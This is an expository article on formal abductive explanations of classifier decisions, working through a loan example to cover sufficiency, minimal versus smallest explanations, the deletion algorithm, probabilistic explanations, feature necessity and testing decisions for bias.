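# Minimal abductive explanations of classifier decisions: giving one, several or all

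## What is an abductive explanation, and what does "minimal" mean?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. An abductive explanation shows why it put a particular input in its class by listing some of the input's features whose values guarantee that class, whatever values the other features take. For example, if a bank's software approves a loan and the explanation is the applicant's credit score, then the software approves every applicant with that score, whatever their age or wealth.

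Abductive explanations belong to formal, or logic-based, explainability, a branch of explainable AI. The best-known explainable AI tools, SHAP and LIME, instead give every feature a score for its importance. Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023) point out in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* that these tools rely on the model's output for only a small fraction of the possible inputs. Another tool, Anchors, is more similar to abductive explanation because it selects a few features, but it requires only that the decision very probably stay the same, while an abductive explanation allows no exceptions. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) therefore describe an anchor, in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, as a probabilistic extension of the stricter notion.

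One decision can have many such explanations. Whether a person needs to see one, several or all of them depends on what counts as an explanation.

### A loan decision

Biradar and colleagues use a small rule for approving loans that is easy to check by hand. The rule looks at an applicant's age, the purpose of the loan, the credit score and the bank balance, and it accepts the application in any of these cases:

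- the applicant is over 20 and wants the money for education;
- the credit score is above 700;
- the bank balance is above 50,000.

The applicant in the example is 30, wants the loan for education, and has a credit score of 750 and 60,000 in the bank. This applicant meets every condition, so the rule accepts, though any one of the three grounds would have been enough.

### Sufficient sets and minimal explanations

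*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) sets out the standard vocabulary in full. It starts from a list of m features. Each feature i has a domain Dᵢ, the set of values it can take, which may be numbers, like a bank balance, or categories, like the purpose of a loan. The feature space F = D₁ × … × Dₘ is the set of all possible combinations of feature values. A classifier is a function κ that assigns a class to every point of F, and it is usually assumed not to assign the same class to all of them. The instance v = (v₁, …, vₘ) is the input whose classification needs explaining.

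The basic definitions cover the whole feature space, including inputs that will never occur. *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems* (Liu and Lorini, 2021) allows for models that leave out impossible combinations, such as a pregnant man. Some methods check explanations only against a sample of classified inputs.

Call a set S of features sufficient for the decision on v if

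Suff(S):  ∀x ∈ F: [∀i ∈ S: xᵢ = vᵢ] → κ(x) = κ(v)

Izza and colleagues call a set of features S a weak abductive explanation if the classifier assigns the instance's class to every input in the feature space that agrees with the instance on all features in S.

For the loan applicant, {Credit} is sufficient because the rule accepts anyone with a score of 750, whatever the values of the other three features. {Age} is not sufficient, since the rule refuses a 30-year-old who wants a car, has a score of 600 and has 1,000 in the bank. A single counterexample like this is enough to show that a set of features is not sufficient.

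The formula fixes features at their exact values, so the set {Age, Purpose} is shorthand for "Age = 30 and Purpose = education". It guarantees a loan to applicants who are 30 and want to pay for education. The rule would support a more general statement, because the age limit is 20, but the set doesn't show that limit.

When inputs have a fixed list of features, as in nearly all work on abductive explanations, at least one sufficient set always exists. The full set of features qualifies, because the only input that agrees with the instance on every feature is the instance itself. For other kinds of input, a sufficient set may not exist. In *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) describe a classifier that finds positive sentiment in the text "great" and negative sentiment in "not great". If an explanation has to be a piece of the text, even the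 whole of "great" is not a sufficient explanation, because "not great" contains it and is classified differently. They found such clashes in nine of the ten molecular, protein, peptide and sentiment datasets they examined.

Sufficiency alone permits padding. If {Credit} guarantees the loan, so does {Credit, Age}, because fixing one more feature only shrinks the set of inputs that have to come out the same. The second definition rules this out:

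Min(S):  Suff(S) ∧ ∀T ⊊ S: ¬Suff(T)

A set of features S is a minimal explanation if it is sufficient and removing one or more of its features never leaves a sufficient set. To test a sufficient set for minimality, it is enough to remove each feature on its own and check that the remaining set is not sufficient. Larger removals need no separate check, because adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient. If any smaller subset of S were sufficient, S with just one feature removed would be sufficient too.

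Four features have 2⁴ = 16 subsets. Twelve of these contain Credit or Bank, and all twelve are sufficient. The other four are the empty set, {Age}, {Purpose} and {Age, Purpose}, of which only the last is sufficient. That makes 13 sufficient sets. Sorted by size, they look like this:

| Features in the set | Subsets | Sufficient | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2: {Credit}, {Bank} |
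| 2 | 6 | 6 | 1: {Age, Purpose} |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | 13 | 3 |

The remaining ten sufficient sets all contain one of the three minimal ones plus something that the guarantee does not need.

### Minimal does not mean smallest

{Age, Purpose} has two features and {Credit} has one, yet both are minimal. Minimality depends only on a set's own subsets, and {Credit} is not a subset of {Age, Purpose}. A smallest explanation is a minimal explanation with the fewest features, and the loan applicant has two, {Credit} and {Bank}. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) notes that every smallest explanation is minimal, but a minimal explanation is not always a smallest one.

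The same difference appears beyond the loan rule, in a university admissions classifier that Shih and colleagues study. The classifier uses four yes-or-no features: work experience, first-time applicant, entrance exam passed, and good grades. A student with a yes on all four is admitted, and this decision has three minimal explanations. The first consists of work experience and grades, the second of work experience, first-time applicant and exam, and the third of first-time applicant, exam and grades. Only the first is a smallest explanation, because it has two features and the others have three.

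It also matters in practice, because the usual way to compute an explanation produces a minimal one, which may not be the smallest. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) describes the procedure. It starts with all the features of the instance, goes through them in some order, and drops each one if the remaining features are still sufficient. For the loan applicant, if the procedure tries Credit first, it drops Credit because {Age, Purpose, Bank} is sufficient. If it tries Bank next, it drops that too, because {Age, Purpose} is sufficient. It can't then drop Age or Purpose, so the result is {Age, Purpose}. If it instead tries Age, then Purpose, then Credit, it drops all three and the result is {Bank}. The order in which a program happens to list the features can therefore decide which explanation the applicant sees.

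This procedure needs one sufficiency check per feature. Finding a smallest explanation involves searching among all the minimal ones, which Ignatiev and colleagues say takes exponentially many checks in the worst case. Even for decision trees, where a minimal explanation is easy to compute, *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) proves that no efficient algorithm finds a smallest one unless P equals NP.

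### Where the idea and its names come from

The definition has two older sources. One is the theory of Boolean functions, which map true-or-false inputs to a true-or-false output. An implicant of such a function is a combination of input values that forces the output to be true, and a prime implicant is an implicant with nothing superfluous in it. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, illustrate the link to explanations with another admissions rule. An applicant must pass the entrance exam and must also satisfy at least one further condition: having applied before, having high grades or having work experience. The rule has three prime implicants for admission, the exam combined with each of the further conditions. Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but his grades are not high. His admission has only two minimal explanations, because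 the combination of exam and high grades does not describe him. Prime implicants belong to the classifier as a whole. A minimal explanation is a prime implicant that also fits the instance. (For a rejected applicant, one takes the prime implicants of the negated rule.)

The other source is abduction, reasoning from an observation to something that would explain it. The logical version starts with a background theory, a set of possible hypotheses and an observation. An explanation is a subset of the hypotheses that is consistent with the theory and, together with it, entails the observation. *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* (2023) gives a toy example about fantasy creatures. Pointy ears and non-human skin explain why a creature is evil, because creatures with both features exist (orcs) and all of them are evil.

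In an abductive explanation of a classifier's decision, the theory is the classifier, the hypotheses are the statements that feature i has the value vᵢ, and the observation is the decision. Some researchers have recently disputed whether this is abduction in the classical sense. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) argue in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* that it is. The consistency condition is always met, because the remaining features can be given the instance's own values, and the entailment condition is the same as sufficiency. This seems right for classifiers that can be expressed in logic.

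Both lines reached machine learning in 2018. Shih and colleagues converted Bayesian network classifiers, which decide by probabilities, into decision diagrams with the same input-output behaviour, and read off what they called prime implicant explanations, or PI-explanations. Ignatiev and colleagues encoded a model as a set of logical or numerical constraints and used a solver to check sufficiency, testing this on neural networks. They called the result an "abductive explanation", now usually shortened to AXp. Darwiche and Hirth then renamed the PI-explanation a "sufficient reason". Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, treat all three names as referring to one notion. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) likewise calls the two perspectives equivalent, and prefers abduction only because it extends more readily to classifiers with non-Boolean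 features and to models that predict numbers.

The adjectives in these terms cause more confusion than the nouns. In *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) use "minimal sufficient reason" for an explanation with the fewest features. Weinbauer and colleagues use the same phrase for any prime implicant, of any size. Shih and colleagues use both ideas in one paper. Their introduction describes the "smallest subset of features", but their formal definition requires only that no feature be removable. The table lists the terms a reader is likely to encounter.

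| Work | Any sufficient set | Minimal explanation | Smallest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignatiev and colleagues | explanation | subset-minimal explanation | cardinality-minimal explanation |
| Audemard and colleagues | abductive explanation | sufficient reason | minimal sufficient reason |
| *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* | sufficient reason | minimal sufficient reason | minimum sufficient reason |
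| Bassan and colleagues | sufficient reason | subset-minimal sufficient reason | cardinally minimal sufficient reason |

A claim about "minimal sufficient reasons" can therefore be true in one paper and false in another, so readers have to check each paper's definition. Below, "minimal" means that no feature can be removed without making the explanation insufficient, and "smallest" means having the fewest features.

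### What an explainer can return

Minimal explanations show why the decision came out as it did, while contrastive explanations show why it did not come out otherwise. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values can be changed so that the decision changes. The loan applicant has two, {Credit, Bank, Age} and {Credit, Bank, Purpose}. To be refused, the applicant would need a low score, a low balance, and either a lower age or a different purpose. Each contrastive explanation shares at least one feature with every minimal explanation, which is useful for finding them.

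An explainer is a function that takes a classifier and an instance, and sometimes a sample of other inputs, and returns a set of explanations. Weinbauer and colleagues define it more narrowly, as a function that returns exactly one, on the ground that where there are several one may simply choose. But choosing one is already a decision about what to leave out. For the loan applicant, an explainer could return any of the following:

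1. one minimal explanation, for instance {Age, Purpose};
2. some of the minimal explanations, for instance the two smallest, {Credit} and {Bank};
3. all three minimal explanations;
4. all 13 sufficient sets, padding included.

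## What does minimality remove, and does it ever remove something real?

Ten of the loan applicant's 13 sufficient sets are not minimal. An explainer that returns only the three minimal sets gives the applicant much less to read and loses no information, because those three determine the other ten. This holds only if an explanation has to guarantee the decision. If it only has to make the decision likely, removing the non-minimal sets can remove a better explanation than any that remains.

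### The deletion algorithm

The procedure that produced {Age, Purpose} and {Bank} for the loan applicant started from all four features, but it can start from any sufficient set S. It tests each feature in S once and removes it permanently if the other features left in S are still sufficient.

S stays sufficient throughout, because the algorithm removes a feature only if the remaining ones are still sufficient. It is less obvious that the result is minimal, because the algorithm may keep a feature while S is still large, and removing others later might seem to make that feature removable too.

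A feature that the algorithm keeps can't become redundant after later removals. Suppose the algorithm keeps feature i when the current set is S, because S∖{i} is not sufficient. The final set R is a subset of S, so R∖{i} is a subset of S∖{i}. Adding features to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient, so if R∖{i} were sufficient, S∖{i} would be too, which the check has already ruled out. One pass over the features is therefore enough.

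*On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* gives a more cautious version, which returns to the first feature after every removal. For exact guarantees, the repeated checks are unnecessary, because a feature found to be needed is still needed after later removals. The algorithm is much older than explainable AI. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, trace it at least to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, and note that some writers see it as implicit in nineteenth-century work.

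How long a check takes depends on the classifier, and decision trees make it easy. A decision tree tests one feature at a time, and each result leads either to another test or to a leaf, which gives a class. To check a set S, Izza and colleagues start at the top of the tree and follow every branch, except that when the tree tests a feature in S, they follow only the branch that matches the instance. If they reach a leaf with a different class from the instance's predicted class, S is not sufficient.

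### Redundant tests in decision trees

Many researchers regard decision trees as self-explanatory because anyone can read the path of tests that led to a decision. Izza and colleagues measured how much of that path the decision needs.

One of their examples is a textbook tree that predicts whether a user will read or skip a message. It predicts "skip" for every long message and "read" for every short message that starts a new thread. For a short follow-up, it predicts "read" only when the user knows the author. The path for a short follow-up from a known author tests length, thread and author, but the thread test is redundant. {Length, Author} is sufficient because the tree also predicts "read" for a short message that starts a new thread.

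For their main experiment, they trained trees on 67 public datasets with between 2 and 58 features. They used two learning programs. Interpretable AI (IAI) is designed to produce readable trees, and they limited its trees to a depth of six. Incremental Tree Induction (ITI) is older, and they turned on pruning to keep its trees small. They then ran the deletion algorithm on the paths.

| | IAI | ITI |
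|---|---|---|
| Paths with at least one redundant feature, on average | 32.1% | 46.9% |
| Share of the feature space that follows such a path, on average | 20.1% | 37.7% |
| The same share in the worst tree | 89% | 98% |
| Average time to remove the redundancy from a tree | 0.06 s | 0.29 s |

Individual trees differ widely from these averages. In the IAI tree for a dataset about cars, 86% of the 22 paths had at least one redundant feature, and on those paths an average of 45% of the features were redundant. In the tree for handwritten digits, none of the 61 paths had any. On average, the paths with redundant features cover a fifth of the feature space for one program and just over a third for the other. Izza and colleagues' conclusion that the trees fail to give a succinct explanation for the "vast majority" of inputs is true only of the worst trees. The shares of feature space give every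 possible input equal weight, however unlikely it is to occur.

Deeper trees have longer paths to trim. One ITI path of length 40 had explanations of only five or six features. Repetition may explain some of that gap, since ITI often tests the same feature more than once on a path.

Even four published trees from OSDT and GOSDT, two programs that search for the best possible small tree, had redundant features on 55% to 75% of their paths. One of these trees predicts the outcome of tic-tac-toe from five squares. One of its paths tests all five, but knowing that X holds the top-right and bottom-right corners is enough to determine the prediction.

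Some redundancy is unavoidable. Suppose a classifier has m yes-or-no features and answers "yes" if at least one feature is "yes". A tree for this rule has to test the features one after another. If the first m − 1 features tested are "no" and the last is "yes", the path contains m features. But the last feature alone is enough to guarantee the answer, so the path is m times as long as the explanation. Izza and colleagues prove that every tree that computes this rule correctly has such a path.

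Whether trimming removes something real depends on what the reader wants to know. The tree did test the thread before it predicted "read", and a developer who is tracing the program's steps needs to see that test. Someone who wants to know which facts guaranteed the decision doesn't need it. Sufficiency depends only on which class each input receives, so two programs that classify every input identically have the same minimal explanations, even if they work in completely different ways.

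The choice of starting set matters more, because deletion can only find explanations inside the set it starts from. In the message example, a long follow-up from an unknown author reaches "skip" after a single test, on length. If deletion starts from the features on that path, it can return only {Length}. But {Thread, Author} is also a minimal explanation, because the prediction for a follow-up from an unknown author is "skip" at any length. Deletion misses this explanation because neither feature is on the path.

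Even if the algorithm starts from all the features, it may remove one that another explanation needs. When it reduces the loan applicant's features to {Bank}, it discards the credit score, which would have guaranteed the loan by itself. The score is redundant only once the bank balance is fixed. The explainer avoids losing such information only if it keeps every minimal explanation.

### Why the minimal sets are enough

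The argument has two parts. First, adding more of the instance's feature values to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, because every input that fits the larger set also fits the smaller one. The deletion algorithm relies on this same fact.

The added values must be the instance's own. A credit score of 750 and an age of 19 would also guarantee a loan, but they do not describe a 30-year-old applicant.

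The second half runs in the other direction. Every sufficient set contains a minimal explanation, because the deletion algorithm will find one inside it. Together the two halves give a simple test, in which 𝓜 stands for the full set of minimal explanations:

Suff(S) ⟺ some M ∈ 𝓜 is a subset of S

For the loan applicant, 𝓜 consists of {Credit}, {Bank} and {Age, Purpose}. The set {Age, Credit} is sufficient because it contains {Credit}, which is a member of 𝓜, while {Age} is not sufficient because it contains no member of 𝓜. Testing every subset of the four features this way recovers all 13 sufficient sets, namely the 12 that include Credit or Bank, and {Age, Purpose}.

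The three minimal explanations also show which changes could have altered the decision. Izza and colleagues prove that changing a group of features can alter the decision exactly when the remaining features are not sufficient for it. Changing only the credit score and the bank balance therefore cannot make the classifier refuse the loan, because {Age, Purpose} is unchanged and is sufficient for approval.

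All of this requires the complete list. If {Credit} were missing from it, the test would recover only ten of the 13 sufficient sets, and if the list contained only {Age, Purpose}, the test would recover four.

The proof doesn't depend on which inputs the guarantee covers, but it does require the guarantee to hold for all of them. The proof therefore still works if constraints between features rule some inputs out, or if the explainer checks only a sample, although minimality then has other problems.

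### When the decision only has to be likely

A single exception is enough to stop an explainer from dropping a feature, so exact explanations can become too long for people to use. One response is to tolerate a few exceptions. A probabilistic explanation is a set of the instance's feature values that makes the decision likely enough. (Papers also call it a δ-relevant set or a δ-sufficient reason.) Its precision is the share of the inputs fitting the set that receive the instance's class:

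P(S) = |{x ∈ F: x agrees with v on S and κ(x) = κ(v)}| / |{x ∈ F: x agrees with v on S}|

The set qualifies if P(S) ≥ δ, where δ is a threshold the user chooses. Setting δ = 1 gives ordinary sufficiency. The formula counts all inputs equally, though other versions weight them by how often they occur.

Tolerating exceptions can shorten explanations considerably. Izza and colleagues, in their paper on probabilistic explanations, give a small decision tree in which one decision has a minimal explanation with two features. Fixing only one of them preserves the decision for 15 of the 16 inputs that share its value, so that feature is enough at a threshold of 0.93. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, report that tolerating exceptions shortened explanations by a third to two thirds for binarised neural networks, whose weights take only two values.

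The drawback is that adding a feature can now make a qualifying set fail. This can happen with only two binary features. Suppose a classifier assigns class 1 to (0,0), (0,1) and (1,1), and class 0 to (1,0). The instance is (1,1) and the threshold is 0.7.

| Set | Inputs that fit | In class 1 | Precision | Qualifies at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | all four | 3 | 0.75 | yes |
| {x₁} | (1,0), (1,1) | 1 | 0.5 | no |
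| {x₂} | (0,1), (1,1) | 2 | 1 | yes |
| {x₁, x₂} | (1,1) | 1 | 1 | yes |

The empty set qualifies, but {x₁}, which contains it, does not. As before, fixing another feature leaves fewer inputs that fit. If every input in a group has class 1, so does every input in a smaller part of that group. The earlier proof needed nothing else. A share of 75%, however, need not carry over to a smaller part. Here it is the average of 100% among the inputs with x₁ = 0 and 50% among those with x₁ = 1. The instance has x₁ = 1, so fixing x₁ discards two inputs in class 1 and keeps the only exception.

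Here minimality removes something real. The empty set qualifies and is contained in every other set, so it is the only minimal explanation. From it, a reader learns only that class 1 is common. Minimality excludes {x₂}, even though that single feature guarantees the decision. The reader also can't recover the other qualifying sets from the minimal one, because the rule that worked for the loan applicant would wrongly include {x₁}.

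The empty set is also the only minimal explanation for every decision in a class whenever that class makes up at least a share δ of the feature space. In the example, a threshold of 0.8 would exclude the empty set and make {x₂} minimal again. A user who sees only minimal sets at one threshold cannot tell that a slightly stricter threshold would have given a much better answer. An explainer can avoid this by reporting the precision of several sets, including some that are not minimal.

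### What "locally minimal" can miss

A single pass of the deletion algorithm is also no longer enough to remove every unnecessary feature. If the algorithm starts from {x₁, x₂} at the threshold of 0.7 and tests x₂ first, it keeps x₂ because {x₁} fails. It then removes x₁, because {x₂} qualifies, and stops. But x₂ has now become removable, since the empty set qualifies. Izza and colleagues present a single pass as a method for finding what they call a locally minimal explanation, but in this case the result is not locally minimal.

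A qualifying set is locally minimal if removing any one of its features leaves a set that does not qualify. To guarantee such a set, the algorithm must repeat its passes until one removes nothing. For exact guarantees, "locally minimal" and "minimal" mean the same, because a set that no longer qualifies after losing one feature also does not qualify after losing more. For probabilistic explanations they can differ, since removing two or three features together may leave a qualifying set even when removing any one of them does not.

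The two-feature classifier does not have this problem because its only locally minimal set is the empty set. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* gives an example with three binary features where the problem does occur. The classifier in this example assigns class 0 when exactly two features are 1, and class 1 otherwise. The instance is (1,1,1) and the threshold is 5/8.

- With all three features fixed, the precision is 1.
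- With any two fixed, it is 1/2, because changing the third feature to 0 changes the class.
- With any one fixed, it is again 1/2.
- With none fixed, it is 5/8, because five of the eight inputs are in class 1.

Only the full set of three features and the empty set qualify. The deletion algorithm starts from the full set, cannot remove any single feature, and returns all three. Further passes return the same set. It is locally minimal, although the explainer could have removed all three features at once.

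Ruling out such cases may require searching many subsets. The same paper proves that, unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm finds a minimal probabilistic explanation for every decision tree and threshold. It also identifies easier cases, including trees in which changing a feature from 0 to 1 never turns a positive decision into a negative one. For exact explanations of decision trees, the deletion algorithm finds a minimal one quickly.

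Bassan and colleagues show that the difficulty comes from explaining one decision at a time. They also consider explaining the classifier as a whole, by averaging a feature set's precision over all inputs, taking each in turn as the instance. Adding a feature never lowers that average. In the two-feature example it is 0.625 for the empty set, 0.75 for {x₁} or {x₂}, and 1 for both. Deletion therefore finds a truly minimal set again, but the set describes the classifier's average behavior and may fit a particular person's case badly.

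For single decisions, the gap between locally minimal and minimal explanations seems small in practice, at least for decision trees. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva cite earlier experiments on such trees in which 99.8% of the approximate explanations were truly minimal. This is good evidence that the quick method rarely leaves in a feature it could have removed. The figure does not measure how often the minimal set, like the empty set above, is less informative than one the explainer discarded.

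## What can a reader not learn from one minimal explanation?

As the loan example showed, the minimal explanation that the deletion algorithm returns depends on the order in which it tests the features. Of the 24 possible orders, ten lead to {Credit}, ten to {Bank} and four to {Age, Purpose}. The algorithm returns {Age, Purpose} only if it tests both Credit and Bank before the other two features.

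All three explanations are correct, but they give the applicant quite different ideas of how the lender decides. An applicant who sees only one cannot tell that the others exist.

### Who sets the order

The order in which an algorithm tests features is often arbitrary. In *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, Sonna and Grastien (2025) work through an example in which the algorithm tests ten features of a borrower in the order they are listed. They note that a different order could give a different explanation, and they accept any minimal one.

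Whoever runs the algorithm can also choose the order to get a particular minimal explanation M. If the algorithm tests every feature outside M first, it drops all of them, because M is sufficient, and then keeps all of M, because M is minimal. Excluding a single feature is even easier, since it requires no knowledge of the possible explanations. A lender that would rather not mention age can test Age first, and the algorithm will drop it whenever the other features are sufficient.

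A company that explains its own decisions may have reasons to favour some of the possible explanations over others. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes providers who knowingly pick the one that best serves their interests. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an outside auditor would notice. Counterfactual explanations describe a change to the input that would have altered the decision. In one example, the provider claims to prefer explanations that change as few features as possible, but secretly avoids any that change a person's sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor, who has the provider's code and can rerun it, finds nothing wrong in the first ten cases. In the first 100, eight explanations are worse than the stated preference allows.

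Minimal explanations may be even harder for an auditor to challenge than counterfactuals. An auditor can object that a counterfactual is worse than the provider's stated preference, but {Bank} and {Age, Purpose} both pass every formal check for a minimal explanation. The auditor has no ground for objecting to either unless the provider committed to an order beforehand. Even with a published order, this applicant's explanation omits age if Age comes first. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that, for explanation methods in general, there is no objective reason to prefer one plausible explanation over another, so judges and regulators struggle to decide whether an explanation is acceptable.

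### What follows from one explanation

Suppose the applicant is told that {Age, Purpose} is a minimal explanation but doesn't know how the rule works. Only some of the conclusions that sound natural follow from this.

| Conclusion | Does it follow? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Every 30-year-old who wants the money for education gets the loan | Yes | The set is sufficient |
| A lower credit score and bank balance would not have led to a refusal | Yes | Age and purpose would be unchanged |
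| Age makes a difference to the decision on some applicants | Yes | The set is minimal |
| The credit score and bank balance played no part | No | Each guarantees the loan by itself |
| The classifier would have refused this applicant at the age of 19 | No | The credit score would still guarantee the loan |
| Age mattered more than the credit score | No | The score is enough alone, while age is not |
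| The classifier refuses people who do not fit the explanation | No | It accepts a 45-year-old car buyer with a score of 720 |

The third conclusion follows because {Age, Purpose} is minimal. This means {Purpose} alone is not sufficient, so the classifier refuses at least one possible applicant who wants the money for education. If that applicant were 30 and otherwise the same, they would fit {Age, Purpose} and the classifier would accept them. So there are two possible applicants who differ only in age and receive different decisions. In one such pair, both applicants want to pay for education and have a score of 600 and a bank balance of 1,000, but one is 19 and the other is 30.

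This concerns applicants in general and doesn't show that age made a difference to the person who received the explanation. Biradar and colleagues write that the applicant can infer only that age and purpose "played a big role" in the decision. Even that seems too much to infer, because the rule would still approve the loan if the applicant were 19 and wanted a car.

### Necessary and relevant features

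Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, give definitions that make it possible to say exactly what one explanation leaves open. A feature is necessary for a decision if it appears in every minimal explanation of that decision, and relevant if it appears in at least one. A feature that appears in none is irrelevant. It follows that, for any single minimal explanation M:

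necessary features ⊆ M ⊆ relevant features

A reader who has only M therefore knows that every feature in M is relevant and that no feature outside it is necessary. The reader does not know which features in M are necessary, or which features outside it are relevant.

Capdevielle and Cifuentes (2025), in *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness*, give an example with a decision tree that recommends films. One film is 90 minutes long, dates from 2005, has a rating of 0.85 and is not historical. Its classification has two minimal explanations, {Duration, Rating} and {Duration, Year}. Duration is necessary because it appears in both, rating and year are relevant because each appears in one, and the historical label is irrelevant because it appears in neither. Someone who sees only {Duration, Rating} cannot tell that duration is necessary but rating is not, or that year could replace rating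 but the historical label could not.

In the loan example, all four features are relevant and none is necessary. If a decision has only one minimal explanation, every feature in it is necessary, but a reader who sees one explanation cannot tell whether it is the only one. Darwiche and Hirth reserve the word "because" for decisions that have only one. In their admissions example, Susan passed the exam, has high grades, is applying for the first time and has no work experience. The classifier admits her "because" she passed the exam and has high grades. It also admits Greg, but his admission has two minimal explanations, so they do not allow "because" with either one. Everyday explanations rarely follow this restriction, and a person who receives one minimal explanation is likely to read it as a "because" statement.

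Changing a necessary feature alone can change the decision, but changing it along with other features may not. Darwiche and Hirth give a classifier with three yes-or-no features that answers "yes" when the third is "yes" and the other two match. When all three are "yes", the only minimal explanation contains all three, so each is necessary. Changing either of the first two features alone reverses the answer, but changing both leaves it at "yes" because they still match.

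### Testing a decision for bias

Necessity matters to auditors when a decision should not depend on some feature, such as gender or ethnicity. Darwiche and Hirth call such features protected, and call a decision biased if changing only protected features could change it. They prove that a decision is biased exactly when every minimal explanation of it contains at least one protected feature.

The proof has two short steps:

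1. Suppose some minimal explanation contains no protected feature. Changing the protected features leaves that explanation intact, so the decision stays the same, and it is unbiased.
2. Suppose every minimal explanation contains a protected feature. Then the set of all unprotected features is not sufficient, because a sufficient set always contains a minimal explanation, and this one would have no protected feature in it. So some input agrees with the instance on every unprotected feature but receives a different class. The two inputs differ only in protected features, and the decision is biased.

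Darwiche and Hirth state the result for yes-or-no features, but neither step depends on that.

The explanations need not all contain the same protected feature. One of Darwiche and Hirth's classifiers admits applicants with good grades if they also passed the entrance exam, are male or come from a rich hometown. Bob is a man from a rich hometown who has good grades but failed the exam. His admission has two minimal explanations, {Grades, Male} and {Grades, Hometown}. If gender and hometown are both protected, the decision is biased, since a woman from a poorer hometown with the same grades and exam result would not get in. But neither protected feature is necessary, so an auditor who changed Bob's gender and hometown one at a time would see no effect and might wrongly clear the decision.

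A classifier is biased if it makes at least one biased decision, but the evidence can come from an unbiased one. Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown. Her minimal explanations are {Grades, Exam} and {Grades, Hometown}. Her admission is unbiased because {Grades, Exam} contains no protected feature. But {Grades, Hometown} shows that the classifier is biased, by the same argument that showed age matters for some loan applicants. Two women with good grades who both failed the exam would receive different decisions if only one of them came from a rich hometown.

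Now suppose that age is protected in the loan example. The decision is unbiased, because {Credit} and {Bank} do not contain age. The classifier is biased, because {Age, Purpose} does. A reader who sees only one of the three can settle just one of these questions:

| Explanation shown | Is this decision biased? | Is the classifier biased? |
|---|---|---|
| {Age, Purpose} | Cannot tell | Yes |
| {Credit} or {Bank} | No | Cannot tell |

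A 19-year-old with the same score and balance would also have got this loan, but a reader shown only {Age, Purpose} could easily conclude that the lender approved it on the basis of age. The rule refuses some applicants only for being too young, and a reader shown only {Credit} could easily conclude that the lender ignores age. Twenty of the 24 test orders lead to an explanation without age, so if the order is arbitrary, this applicant will usually not see the classifier's bias.

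Seeing several explanations does not help if the important one is missing. Darwiche and Hirth warn that some older algorithms for listing prime implicants leave out any not needed to describe the classifier. In their example, a classifier answers "yes" if X and Z are both "yes", or if Y is "yes" and Z is "no". When all three features are "yes", the minimal explanations are {X, Z} and {X, Y}, but such an algorithm may omit {X, Y}. If Z were protected, the omission would make an unbiased decision look biased.

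### Auditing without the full list

An auditor with access to the classifier can apply the bias test without listing every minimal explanation. The proof shows that one sufficiency check is enough, because the decision is biased exactly when the unprotected features together are not sufficient. For the loan applicant, {Purpose, Credit, Bank} is sufficient, so the decision is unbiased with respect to age. The auditor can then run the deletion algorithm from that set to get a minimal explanation without age and show it as proof.

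In *Formal Abductive Explanations for Navigating Mental Health Help-Seeking and Diversity*, Sonna, Momo and Grastien (2026) used this method on a neural network. They trained it on a survey of 1,257 people in the tech industry to predict whether a person had sought mental health treatment, and it was 74% accurate. For each prediction, they looked for an explanation that did not contain gender. They found one for 864 people and none for the other 393, so 31% of the predictions were biased in Darwiche and Hirth's sense. These included nearly half of the predictions that a person had not sought treatment and about a sixth of the predictions that a person had.

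They then ran the same check on each of the other 18 features. Family history of mental illness was necessary most often, for 627 of the 1,257 predictions. These figures are exact and cover all the minimal explanations of each prediction, although the researchers never listed those explanations. They show what the predictions depend on, but that dependence is not necessarily unfair. Some of the dependence on gender may reflect real differences in mental health, and the researchers give postpartum depression as an example.

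The lender who tests Age first to keep it out of the explanation runs the same procedure as this auditor. The procedure gives a sound answer about the decision, but that answer misleads a reader who takes it to describe the classifier.

### Proxies and private information

An explanation can leave out a protected feature and still depend on it indirectly. Sonna and Grastien study this problem, known as proxy discrimination, with examples from a public dataset of German borrowers. In that data, no woman who was single borrowed money for a car. The classifier rates a borrower they call Yahya a good risk, and the explanation consists of his age, savings, loan duration, purpose (a car) and marital status (single). The explanation omits gender, but only men in the data can fit it.

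Sonna and Grastien count a decision as biased if every one of its explanations either contains the protected feature or fits only one protected group. Yet they show only one of Yahya's explanations and conclude from it that the decision is biased. This doesn't follow from their definition, because another explanation might leave out the purpose or the marital status and fit women as well.

They could have settled the question without a full list. If the rule about single women and cars is the only such constraint, two sufficiency checks are enough, one leaving out gender and purpose and the other leaving out gender and marital status. The decision is biased in this sense if neither remaining set is sufficient. If either is sufficient, it contains an explanation that both men and women can fit, so the decision is not biased.

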